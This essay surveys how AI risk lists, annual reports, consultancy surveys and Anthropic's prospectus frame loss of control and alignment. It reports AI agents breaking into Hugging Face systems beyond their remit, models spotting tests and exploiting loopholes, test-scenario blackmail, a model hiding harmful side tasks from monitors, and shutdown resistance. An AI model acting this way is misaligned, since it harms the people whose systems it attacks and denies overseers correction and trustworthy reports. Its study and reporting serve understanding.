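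For each technology, the report gives short lists of good and bad effects. Accountability and job losses come first among the bad effects of AI decision-making. The eighth and last, after "Falling foul of the algorithm", is "Existential threat to humanity". The survey had asked only for dates, so none of the 816 respondents had rated this threat. A reader would also struggle to see how it follows from a machine joining a board.

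The same page lists "less bias" among the benefits. Thirteen months later, bias was fifth on the Forum's list of nine problems. Accounts of how the worry about superintelligence joined the established concerns about AI can miss that some of those concerns, including bias, were also new to business readers.

*The Economist* put loss of control beside other worries to reach a verdict on it. Its special report of June 2016, by Tom Standage, asked in a subtitle whether AI would "cause mass unemployment or even destroy mankind". Aguilar's *Artificial intelligence. The return of the machinery question* (2016), a set of reading notes from Mexico's national university, puts the fear for jobs first, citing an Oxford estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk. It then turns to the existential threat, explaining that the goals of machines and people might prove incompatible. The Economist's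 *March of the machines* (2016), a leading article in the same issue as the special report, described the fear as one of "a sci-fi conflict between people and machines".

*Frankenstein’s paperclips* (2016), an article in The Economist's special report, gave three technical reasons why that fear was "overblown, at least in its current form".

The first objection was that intelligence is not consciousness. Francesca Rossi, who worked on the ethics of AI at IBM, thought it unrealistic that machines would one day wake up and change their minds about what to do. Muehlhauser had made the same point on the Forum's website in 2014. The objection refutes the worry about machines waking up, as they do in films, but does not address Bostrom's, even though the article is named after his paperclip example.

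The next reason was stronger. An "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, would require it to produce each version faster than the last. Most computing problems, even ones much simpler than designing an AI, take far longer as they get bigger. This counts against the sudden rise to superintelligence in Bostrom's thesis, but less against Wiener's warning, because a badly worded goal is just as dangerous in a machine that people improved slowly. The last reason was that machines can learn from experience but do not learn all the time, which was true of the systems of 2016 but is weak evidence about later ones.

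*Frankenstein's paperclips* (Aguilar, 2016) then turned to the "other ethical worries" mentioned in its subtitle, which also said that "Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control". These worries included face recognition that could identify a protester from a photograph years later, the choices a self-driving car must make in an accident, and military robots. Yoshua Bengio wanted a complete ban on military uses. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought machines might behave better than soldiers, because they do not loot, rape or judge badly under stress. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that worrying about advanced AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there, a comparison that sceptics still repeat.

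*The Economist*'s phrase "Techies do not believe" was too strong, given how the leading AI scientists had answered Bostrom's survey. But the article at least gave reasons that readers could check and reject. The Forum's list was more sympathetic to the worry but offered less reasoning to check.

### One writer, three lists

Bernard Marr, a futurist who writes a column for *Forbes* and claims several million social media followers, has listed the dangers of AI often enough that his lists can be compared with each other.

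"Misalignment between our goals and the machine's" is the fourth of five headings in Marr's (2021) *Is Artificial Intelligence Dangerous?*, which promises six risks. Marr imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible but forgets to add that it should respect the rules of the road. The car follows the instruction literally and leaves a trail of accidents. This is a fair small-scale example of Wiener's problem, except that the risk isn't existential, because the police can stop a reckless car.

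Two years later, the list of risks was longer. Marr (2023), in *The 15 Biggest Risks Of Artificial Intelligence*, puts lack of transparency first, bias second, job losses eighth and "existential risks" last. He spends fewer than 100 words on extinction. He writes that systems more intelligent than people "may not be aligned with human values or priorities", and that researchers should work on safety, ethical guidelines and transparency. He gives no example, and a reader new to the idea could not tell from this how such a system would do harm.

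Other parts of the argument appear under other items in the list. The loss of human control comes up under security, in a remark about autonomous weapons. The difficulty of giving a machine moral values has its own item, "ethical dilemmas". A letter in which more than a thousand technologists and business leaders asked laboratories to pause developing advanced AI appears under "AI arms race".

Unexpected behaviour is also an item, directly before extinction. Marr writes there that testing and monitoring can help developers find and fix such problems before they escalate. This is sensible advice for most software. But Bostrom's treacherous turn, part of the argument behind the extinction item, is a reason to distrust it, because a system that is still too weak to get its way would pass the tests, and so testing may fail when it matters most. An editor would probably have noticed this conflict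 in a continuous essay, but it is easier to miss between separate items in a list.

In August 2025 Marr returned to a shorter list. *7 Terrifying AI Risks That Could Change The World* (Marr, 2025) starts with jobs and ends with "AI Will Hurt Us". He introduces that last item with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* and treats the threat as one of malice, which the Forum's writer had explicitly ruled out nine years earlier. He finds it hard to see how anyone would get from ChatGPT to machines "intent or even capable of maliciously harming us". He calls the threat more distant than the others "and perhaps fanciful", but adds that leading researchers take it very seriously and that nobody can ignore it.

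Over four years, the item moved to the end of Marr's lists, and he stopped explaining how the danger would arise. Three articles by one writer are not a representative sample of the genre, and Marr still knew the argument. *The Dangers Of Not Aligning Artificial Intelligence With Human Values* is entirely about the subject, and it uses the reckless car again along with a thought experiment of Bostrom's. It opens with machines that discriminate by race, gender or sexuality, so its readers met bias as the first example of a failure of alignment.

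A writer may save the gravest item for the end of a list, so last place does not have to mean least important. Scholars use much the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers ten themes, starting with privacy and ending with a possible future superintelligence. It orders them by what AI is taken to be: first a tool that people use, then an agent with its own duties, and finally something that surpasses its makers. Superintelligence comes last there because it lies furthest in the future, whereas Marr's phrase "perhaps fanciful" is a judgment about plausibility. Lists can also follow a different order. Santa Clara University's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* lists sixteen issues, starting with technical safety and putting bias fifth.

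| List | Items | First item | Jobs | Bias | Misread goals, control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2015 (bad effects of AI decision-making) | 8 | Accountability | 2nd | "Less bias" is a benefit | 8th |
| World Economic Forum, 2016 | 9 | Unemployment | 1st | 5th | 7th and 8th |
| Marr, 2021 | 5 | Autonomous weapons | None | 5th | 4th |
| Marr, 2023 | 15 | Lack of transparency | 8th | 2nd | 15th |
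| Marr, 2025 | 7 | Jobs | 1st | None | 7th |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | 10 | Privacy | 6th | 4th | 10th |

All of these lists include the worry, while one leaves out jobs and two don't list bias as a problem. By the mid-2010s, writers covering the problems of AI evidently felt obliged to include the worry. Only experiments on readers can settle whether the neighbouring items made them take it less seriously.

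### Rankings by survey

The numbers in these lists only count the items, but the Forum also publishes lists that rank items by expert vote. In November 2016, a month after the list of nine ethical issues, the World Economic Forum (2016) announced that nearly 900 experts had ranked AI and robotics first among 12 emerging technologies in need of better governance.

In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017*, each expert picked three technologies, and more than 40 percent of the experts picked AI and robotics. Biotechnology also passed 40 percent, although governments already regulated it heavily and hardly regulated AI. The experts expected AI and robotics to worsen economic, geopolitical and technological risks more than any of the other technologies would. Across all 12 technologies, however, they thought benefits were more likely than harms, and they rated AI above average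 for both.

An expert could have voted for governing AI because of lost jobs, autonomous weapons or extinction, and the question did not distinguish between these reasons. In the same report's chapter on AI, Nicholas Davies and Thomas Philbeck of the Forum wrote that "some serious thinkers" feared a superintelligence whose goals might "prove not to be aligned with the continued existence of humankind". They called this "only a theoretical threat" for now and devoted most of the chapter to investment, stock-market crashes, bias, cybersecurity and regulation.

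A box by Stuart Russell in the middle of the chapter, though, explains the problem better than any of the lists. Russell called the problem of badly specified goals the "value alignment" problem, or the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that people could turn off the power at strategic moments, but a superintelligent machine would probably take steps to prevent that.

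As a possible solution, Russell then suggested giving the machine the goal of achieving whatever people truly want, without telling it what that is. The machine would have to learn this by watching what people do, and would remain unsure of what they want in the meantime. That uncertainty would give it less reason to pursue one objective regardless of the consequences. It might even let people switch it off, since their wish to do so suggests that it has misunderstood them.

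He acknowledged that this was hard. People are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and they differ from one another, so their behaviour is a poor guide to their values. But he expected companies to have a commercial reason to work on it, because customers would not accept a digital assistant that books employees into $20,000-a-night suites or a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner.

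Between October 2016 and the publication of the 2017 report, the Forum gave its audience two items in a list, a first place in a poll and a full explanation by Russell, a leading specialist. His explanation took less than a page, but he had that space for a single topic. This seems to have mattered more than the audience or the publisher, which were the same in all three cases.

### What one entry for all of AI hides

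In 2022, AI did not yet have a prominent entry of its own in the World Economic Forum's main ranking of global risks. Only two technological risks were near the top, according to the Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). Cyber insecurity ranked seventh in the two-year outlook, and a general entry for adverse technological advances ranked eighth in the ten-year outlook. By 2026, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a separate risk, ranking 30th in the two-year outlook and fifth in the ten-year outlook. None of the other 32 risks climbs as far between the two outlooks, according to the Forum. "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", a category that includes quantum computing, moves only from 33rd to 25th.

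The same survey also asked experts to choose the one risk most likely to cause a worldwide crisis in 2026. AI ranked eighth, with 4 percent choosing it, and entered that top ten for the first time, the World Economic Forum reports. With slightly more than 1,300 respondents, 4 percent is about fifty people.

Eighth place for 2026 is consistent with thirtieth for the next two years because the World Economic Forum calculates the two rankings differently. For the current year, it counts first choices, according to its notes on method, so a risk ranks high if a small group fears it more than anything else. For the longer periods, it averages everyone's severity scores, so the same small group has little effect. The current-year question is also about which crisis is most likely, while the longer-term one is about how severe the harm would be.

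An average score does not show what experts fear. Suppose 100 experts score AI from 1 to 7. Ten fear extinction and give it 7, while the other 90 give it 3, so the average is 3.4. The average would be the same if those ten had given it 7 because they worried about unemployment instead. The maximum of 7 also limits how much weight experts can give to extinction if they multiply each disaster's probability by its size and so rank a small chance of extinction above almost everything else. This limit has some merit, because without it a few extreme answers could decide the whole ranking.

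The separate entry covers very different things, so the concern can be harder to follow from year to year than software is in Gartner's fixed categories. The chapter on AI in the 2026 report deals with labour markets, societies and global security. Experts who expect mass unemployment mark the same line of the questionnaire as those who expect people to lose control of their machines.

The World Economic Forum also counts some of the harm that AI does under other risks. Misinformation ranks second on its two-year top-ten list and fourth on its ten-year list, cyber insecurity ranks sixth and eighth, and inequality ranks seventh on both. An expert who worries about faked videos of politicians can give misinformation a high score without giving AI one.

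The AI entry may rank low in the short term partly because the survey lists many of the AI harms that people already notice under other names. That leaves the entry with whatever respondents expect to come later. The World Economic Forum describes the result as "anxiety about the potentially adverse long-term outcomes of AI". The fifth place doesn't show whether experts have come to share Bostrom's worry or mainly expect automation. The Forum could find out by splitting the entry into lost work and loss of control in a future questionnaire.

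## Where do annual AI reports put it?

Annual reports devoted to AI have far more room than a list of nine problems or a single line in the Global Risks Report, so they can give the fear of losing control of AI its own chapter. They put it under different headings. The State of AI Report, by two investors, uses "Safety". Stanford University's AI Index uses "Responsible AI", and the International AI Safety Report, which scientists write for governments, lists loss of control under "malfunctions".

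### A section of its own, before ChatGPT

The investors Nathan Benaich, who founded the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, and Ian Hogarth started the *State of AI Report* in 2018. It is a free slide deck that now comes out every October. According to Benaich's guide to the report, the first three editions had sections on research, talent, industry, politics and predictions, and VentureBeat listed the same subjects for the fourth. Benaich did mention safety in the launch post for *State of AI Report* (2021), where he wrote that safety research lagged behind the deployment of AI. His next sentence mentioned "other prominent concerns of bias".

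*State of AI Report 2022*, which the investors Benaich and Hogarth launched on 11 October 2022, dropped its section on talent and added one on safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks later, so the new section was not a reaction to the excitement about it. Safety got 13 pages even though the report shrank from 188 pages in 2021 to 114 in 2022, according to the page counts in Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* archive.

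*State of AI Report* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) defines the section's subject as the "catastrophic risks that highly-capable future AI systems could pose to us". The section is almost entirely about this original concern. The definition excludes bias, privacy and lost jobs, and none of the slides are about them.

The section opens with quotations from Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's. It then gives extracts from the AI strategy in which the British government promised to take the long-term risk seriously, and from two surveys of researchers. In one, 69 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety to have higher priority, and in the other, nearly 40 percent of specialists in language processing thought AI could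 cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Benaich and Hogarth seem to have expected some readers to dismiss all this as science fiction, and they wrote that mainstream researchers had long done so.

Several of the later slides, under the heading "Language Model Alignment", are about making chatbots behave well. They describe reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. OpenAI had used this method to make its GPT-3 model better at following instructions.

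Another slide describes an experiment that none of the lists of AI problems mentioned. Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, and during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end. This failure differs from that of Wiener's genie because the researchers had rewarded the right thing. The agents had learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward, and nobody could have noticed until the coin was moved. The failure was harmless in a video game, but it shows that rewarding the right thing may not be enough to teach an AI system the right goal.

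### The count of 300 researchers

The most widely repeated figure from the 2022 edition was the number of safety researchers at large AI labs. In their launch post, Benaich and Hogarth estimated that there were 300, compared with under 100 in the previous year's report.

They don't explain in the post or on the slide how they made the estimate or who counted as a safety researcher. The two versions also differ slightly. In the deck, the 300 are people working full-time on AI safety, with no mention of large labs, and the same slide also mentions new non-profit groups such as the Center for AI Safety. In 2021 the pair estimated fewer than 50, counting only full-time researchers at the major labs. If the 300 includes people at non-profits and universities, some of the growth comes from counting a larger population.

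The number of people working on AI safety probably did grow, but neither the threefold nor the sixfold figure is reliable. More than 750 people had taken part in an online course on the subject, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had moved to spending half his time on safety. Later counts are also complicated by a change in definition. By 2024, Semafor reported, the term "AI safety" had widened from existential risks to include issues such as bias, a change that some people in the field criticised and others praised. Georgetown University researchers used the wider definition to measure the amount of safety research, so their total can't be compared with a count of people working on catastrophic risks.

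Benaich and Hogarth also declared that they had investments in the industry. Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic, an AI company, and their chart comparing funding for safety with funding for more capable AI counts everything Anthropic raised as safety funding. This overstates safety funding, because Anthropic also builds the capable models. Even so, they found that total safety funding was less than the AI laboratory DeepMind spent on its operations in 2018.

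They took sides more openly than editors of trend reports usually do. One of their nine forecasts was that investors and donors would put more than $100 million into dedicated alignment organisations within a year, as people became aware of "the risk we are facing".

### Has security pushed alignment out?

Hogarth left after the 2022 edition. Under Benaich alone, the deck grew to 163 pages in 2023, 213 in 2024 and 313 in 2025. Safety remained a topic, one of ten in 2025 and one of nine in the guide to the 2026 edition. Benaich's guide now describes it as alignment research, model evaluation, governance challenges and risk assessment, and the description no longer includes the words "catastrophic" and "future".

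Benaich's launch essay, *The State of AI Report 2026*, came out on 8 October 2026 with "escalating cyber risks" in its subtitle. Benaich's (2026) summary of the edition, in *State of AI Report 2026*, has a section headed "Safety and security: agents have attacked real systems". Of its roughly 370 words, about 170 cover one cyberattack and its lessons, 80 cover criminals and armed groups who misuse AI, 60 cover the monitoring of models, and the last 60 describe an attempt to train a model to behave better. The word "alignment" does not appear.

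The cyberattack began during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could hack with reduced safeguards. The agents reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private repositories. METR and Redwood, two research groups, found that about 700 agents had joined in after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some joined even though they recognised that cheating this way was unethical and outside their remit.

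Benaich concluded that when agents can reach real systems, "a poorly specified objective can cause harm far beyond the original task". Wiener made nearly the same point in 1960 with his example of a bottle factory. So the most prominent security incident in the 2026 edition is also an alignment failure, and it is much better documented than any in the 2022 edition. Security has replaced the word "alignment" and theוdiscussion of a distant future, but the report still covers much the same subject.

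The heading a report puts the incident under affects the remedy it proposes. Hugging Face had tried to investigate the break-in with commercial AI models, but they refused because the evidence contained attack code, so it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. Benaich concluded that AI companies should give defenders better tools, and he forecast that American labs would launch products for this within a year. That is a sensible remedy if the problem is security, but better defences for the victim would not solve the problem of several hundred agents doing something that some of them had recognised as wrong.

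Benaich does report some work on the second problem. Anthropic trained models on documents explaining the company's principles and on stories that illustrated them, and cut the rate of blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65 to 19 percent. He adds that nobody knows yet whether the gain holds in real use. OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 Astra model could carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed. Astra hid them better than earlier models from monitors that saw only its written reasoning, but it almost never succeeded when the monitors could also see its actions. This mildly encouraging result bears fairly directly on Bostrom's treacherous turn, which assumes that a system can hide what it is up to.

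Other parts of the old argument have moved out of the safety section. Benaich writes another hundred words about AI companies that have paused some of their research and the calls for slower progress that followed. Superintelligence appears under politics. He says it had gone from "a meme in AI circles into a White House executive order".

### Fourteen dimensions at Stanford

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, whose 2026 edition has 423 pages, according to AI News (2026). The "Responsible AI" chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes up 45 of those pages, a little over a tenth. Safety took up almost exactly the same share of the State of AI Report in 2022, so the difference between the two reports is not in how much space they give the subject.

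The editors define responsible AI as the practices that keep AI systems safe, fair and beneficial and make sure they "perform as intended", a phrase close to a definition of alignment. They divide the subject into 14 dimensions, including privacy, fairness, explainability, environmental sustainability, security and safety, but alignment isn't one of them. Even the dimensions whose names suggest alignment cover other problems. "Autonomy" means people's ability to make choices without being manipulated by a chatbot. The example of "human oversight" is an employer who uses AI to screen job applicants and has a person review each rejection. The example of safety is an industrial control system that hands over to manual control when its readings look wrong, which assumes that the system will hand over.

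Most of the chapter is measurements. Editors at the AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases of harm or near-harm in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI describes three of them in detail: antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, romance scams that used faked videos of a Chinese actor, and fake shopping sites that imitated a bankrupt fabric retailer. In all three, the harm came from what people did with AI or from what a company let its chatbot write.

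The finding that got the most attention concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Stanford HAI checked which results the makers of seven leading models had published. They had published 36 of 63 possible results on nine tests of capability, such as mathematics and programming, but only five of 63 on nine tests of responsible AI. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI tests. According to the report, companies do test their models internally, including through "alignment testing", but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

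Apart from that passing reference, the chapter barely mentions alignment by name. The nine missing tests cover bias, factual accuracy, help with hacking or weapons, and the ability to manipulate people. Even if a developer published results for all nine, readers still wouldn't know whether the model would conceal a goal or resist correction.

The same goes for the tests with "safety" in their names, which show how well a model refuses bad requests from people, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro were worried about a machine pursuing its own goal. HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford, combines social bias, self-harm, harassment and similar hazards into one score, and most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Stanford HAI suspects that the leading models are so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate them. In another suite, AILuminate, nearly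 every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to get round its safeguards.

The larger totals surely include some work on alignment. Researchers presented 1,521 papers on responsible AI at six conferences in 2025, and "security and safety" was the biggest group, with 641, ahead of fairness and bias with 462. Many of the 641 may well be about alignment, but the category doesn't separate them. In a survey of businesses that Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 44 percent considered "autonomous/unintended system actions", a new option that year, a relevant risk. It ranked sixth of 15 risks, above fairness (30 percent) and displaced workers (16 percent), and is the closest to loss of control of any in the chapter. But respondents could equally have had smaller failures in mind, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

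Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* probably treats alignment as it does because an index needs figures that can be collected again each year. Its editors complain that even fairness, privacy and explainability lack standardised data, and there is no agreed yearly measure of whether AI systems pursue the right goals. Ignorance is an unlikely reason, since the report's steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that publishes a good deal on alignment.

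Journalists went back to the word "safety" when they covered the chapter. AI News reported that "AI safety benchmarking is not keeping pace" and that the gap between capability and testing for harm had widened, though Stanford HAI had written that the gap "persists". The tests in question include one for social bias in answers to questions, but a reader who knew "AI safety" only from the 2022 State of AI Report would have thought that headline was about catastrophe.

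### Between bias and jobs

After the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the governments that had attended commissioned a scientific report on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2015 open letter, chairs it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* of 2024 already divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and bias was among the problems it covered.

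The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) puts loss of control between bias and jobs. It lists loss of control last among malfunctions, after reliability and bias, and opens the next category, systemic risks, with the labour market. Going by the table of contents, the three risks get similar space, with eight pages for bias, ten for loss of control and nine for jobs. Of the 13 risks in the edition, only damage to the environment gets more space than loss of control, with 11 pages.

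For the second edition, in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Loss of control now comes directly after reliability, and jobs still come next. The section on loss of control is eight pages, shorter than before but the longest on any of the eight remaining risks, and its share of the pages on risks has risen from about a ninth to about a sixth. The section on jobs shrank to five pages.

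Bengio and colleagues pointed out that the Bletchley Declaration had distinguished the dangers of frontier AI from broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. They left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations, but did not argue that bias matters less. These topics are usually grouped together, and editors rarely separate them on purpose. Not everyone involved seems to have wanted the separation. In his foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion".

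"Malfunction" is an odd word for the concern. It fits in one sense, since a system that escapes control is not doing what its makers wanted. But most people would call a machine faulty if it does its job badly, and would expect an engineer to fix it. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it is good at pursuing its goal. Someone who reads about this kind of behavior straight after a section on unreliable software could easily expect better ordinary engineering to fix both problems.

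Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This is a reason not to be too reassured by a score of 0.98 in the AI Index.

### Safety research as a breakthrough

All these reports present the concern as a problem. MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026) includes part of the proposed solution among its ten technologies. It lists mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of an AI model do. Etzioni had argued with Dafoe and Russell in the same magazine ten years earlier.

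In its press release of 12 January 2026, MIT Technology Review (2026) described the list, then in its 25th year, as "innovations poised to make the greatest impact on our world". The list includes interpretability alongside sodium-ion batteries, new nuclear reactors, gene editing, commercial space stations and three other AI entries: programming tools, giant data centres and AI companions. So safety research now appears as a trend in its own right in at least one well-known list.

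If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, watching a system's behaviour is not enough, and interpretability, which looks inside the system, could be one of the few ways to spot the danger. But a list of breakthroughs has no obvious place for that reasoning. Interpretability also helps with plain errors, so a reader can admire it as clever science without learning why anyone thought it urgent. Stanford HAI, by contrast, covers AI companions because of evidence of harm. In a study of more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with one such app, researchers identified six kinds of harm, from verbal abuse to breaches of privacy.

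| Publication | Heading | Neighbouring topics | Implied meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2022 | Safety | Research, industry, politics | A future catastrophe that too few people are working to prevent |
| State of AI Report, 2026 | Safety and security | Cyberattacks, criminal misuse, monitoring | Incidents that have begun and need defences |
| AI Index, 2026 | Responsible AI | Fairness, privacy, transparency, accuracy | A quality of products that outsiders should be able to score |
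| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Malfunctions | Reliability and bias before it, jobs after it | One of several ways in which AI can go wrong |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malfunctions | Reliability before it, jobs after it | A risk that comes with the most capable systems |
| MIT Technology Review, 2026 | Breakthrough technologies | Batteries, reactors, gene editing, AI companions | A scientific advance to look forward to |

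## How do companies and consultancies write about it?

Consultancies write about AI for managers, most of whom have already decided to use it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) is subtitled "On the road to ROI" (return on investment). It reports the firm's online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. Respondents answered questions about how widely their organisations use AI, what it costs and whether it pays.

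McKinsey writes at length about jobs. In its survey, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. Only 14 percent said it had already done so, less than half the share who had predicted this in 2025. McKinsey covers the risks of AI in one short paragraph and one of 17 charts.

### The risks that McKinsey asks about

That paragraph names two risks, the exploitation of technical vulnerabilities and "unauthorized or unintended actions". McKinsey found that "AI high performers" were much more likely than other companies to be working on both. These are the 6 percent of respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of their organisation's earnings and say they have gained significant value from it.

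In the 2025 survey, 51 percent of respondents reported at least one bad result from using AI. According to IDM's *McKinsey*, the most common were inaccuracy (30 percent), cybersecurity problems (10 percent) and trouble with regulations (8 percent). Companies were also trying to reduce other risks, including those related to privacy and explainability.

McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). In the survey, 74 percent considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 percent considered cybersecurity one. For almost every risk, more organisations considered it relevant than were acting on it, and the gap was especially wide for privacy and intellectual property.

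None of these risks is loss of control. The closest is "unauthorized or unintended actions", which resembles the option about autonomous systems in the survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey. But an action is unauthorised only if somebody still has the authority to permit or forbid it, and loss of control means that nobody can enforce that decision any longer.

Managers' answers to McKinsey don't show whether they dismiss the risk of human extinction. McKinsey asks which risks matter to an organisation and which ones it is reducing, and a bank can't do much about extinction. A manager who marks inaccuracy as highly relevant may still accept Bostrom's argument, which McKinsey didn't ask about.

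### How a worry becomes a score

Businesses usually call all this responsible AI. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which draws on an earlier survey of more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, uses the term to cover data governance, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. A company can assign each of these to a department with a budget and a deadline.

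In its 2026 trust survey, McKinsey scored each organisation's "maturity" on four levels across five areas: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and a new one for the control of AI agents. The average score rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3. Only about a third of organisations reached level three in strategy, governance or the control of agents.

McKinsey is scoring the company here, not the AI, so two companies that use the same model can get very different scores. A company can improve its score by training its staff, writing policies and putting somebody in charge. Organisations with a clearly responsible team averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those without one. These steps are sensible, but they don't change what a model will do when nobody is checking.

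It is also unclear how much a higher score reduces harm. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at roughly 8 percent while the average score rose. Since companies were using more AI by then, a steady share might still be an improvement. But almost 60 percent of those that had an incident rated their response as no better than satisfactory, and confidence had fallen since the year before.

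McKinsey, which makes money by advising companies on responsible AI programmes, also argues that investing in them is profitable. In its survey, organisations that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had raised their earnings by more than 5 percent, and McKinsey concludes that such spending is "not a tax on innovation". It is at least as plausible that the earnings led to the spending, because a company that already earns a lot from AI can more easily afford to spend $25 million on governing it. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

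Some AI safety terms have different meanings in these reports. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) uses "human in the loop" to mean that a company has decided when a person must check a model's output "to ensure accuracy". It doesn't discuss whether anyone could stop the system. The report also uses "leadership alignment" to mean that top managers understand how AI can create value for the business, without explaining that "alignment" can also apply to machines.

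Deloitte (2026), another large consultancy, describes the problem under the heading "AI agents are scaling faster than the guardrails". Its survey found that 74 percent of companies planned to use agents within two years, but only 21 percent had a mature way of governing them. Wiener had also worried about speed, but he meant the speed of the machine itself, while Deloitte means that companies are adopting agents faster than they are writing rules for them. The problem Deloitte describes is much easier to solve, because a company can wait to adopt agents until its rules are ready.

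### Agents as insiders

McKinsey's 2025 survey defines AI agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out multistep tasks on their own. The focus on agents made the business reports more concrete about what could go wrong. In the 2026 trust survey, McKinsey wrote that companies had to worry not only about AI "saying the wrong thing" but also about AI doing the wrong thing, such as misusing tools or exceeding the limits set for it. Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk as the main obstacle to using agents fully.

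Reports on agents often treat such behaviour as a security matter. A guide to agents for "tech leaders", in the November 2025 issue of McKinsey's risk magazine, warns in its summary of "novel and complex risks and vulnerabilities" (McKinsey, 2025).

Security staff have long used the term "insider threat" for a person with legitimate access to a company's systems who does damage, through malice or carelessness. Gartner already calls AI agents "digital workers", and an agent that misuses tools and exceeds its authority fits that description well.

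Anthropic described its own systems in much the same way when it prepared to go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company therefore warns, much as it might warn about sabotage by staff, that misaligned models could "undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into its systems and into the training of later models.

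The comparison is useful because it lets a company protect itself without knowing an agent's goals. The company can restrict what the agent has access to, record what it does and require a person's approval for important steps. Those measures help whether the agent has misread its instructions, been manipulated by a criminal or learned a goal that nobody intended. They also suit companies that buy their models, because they can limit a model's access but usually can't retrain it.

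But a company can dismiss a dishonest employee or call the police, and its security staff are usually about as clever as the people they watch. Bostrom's argument is about a system that is cleverer than its guards and has no career to lose. The measures suit the agents of 2026 better than they would suit that system. Anthropic itself warned that its models might soon work too fast for human reviewers to keep up, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

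### Why a prospectus lists so many risks

Before a company can sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospectus includes a section on "risk factors", which describes what could cost investors money. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias and writes that it was meant to warn investors how they might lose money on the venture.

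The law gives companies good reason to list many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important fact, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Courts are also more willing to forgive an optimistic forecast if specific warnings came with it. Leaving out a risk can therefore be very expensive, while adding one takes only a paragraph that few investors will read, so the length of the list reflects legal caution more than managers' concern.

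A company can also get into trouble by describing something only as a possibility when it has already happened. This probably explains some of the awkward wording in Anthropic's filing, such as the admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's had taken up 38 pages of a filing of more than 250. Mills compared the word counts of several technology companies' risk sections and found 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, came second with 50,400, so a long risk section is not unique to a company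 worried about AI's danger to humanity.

Anthropic warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside risks to its business. It said that it might lose important staff or a few large customers, and that regulators might hinder its work. It also mentioned local opposition to data centres, a dispute with the Pentagon and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to pay for computing.

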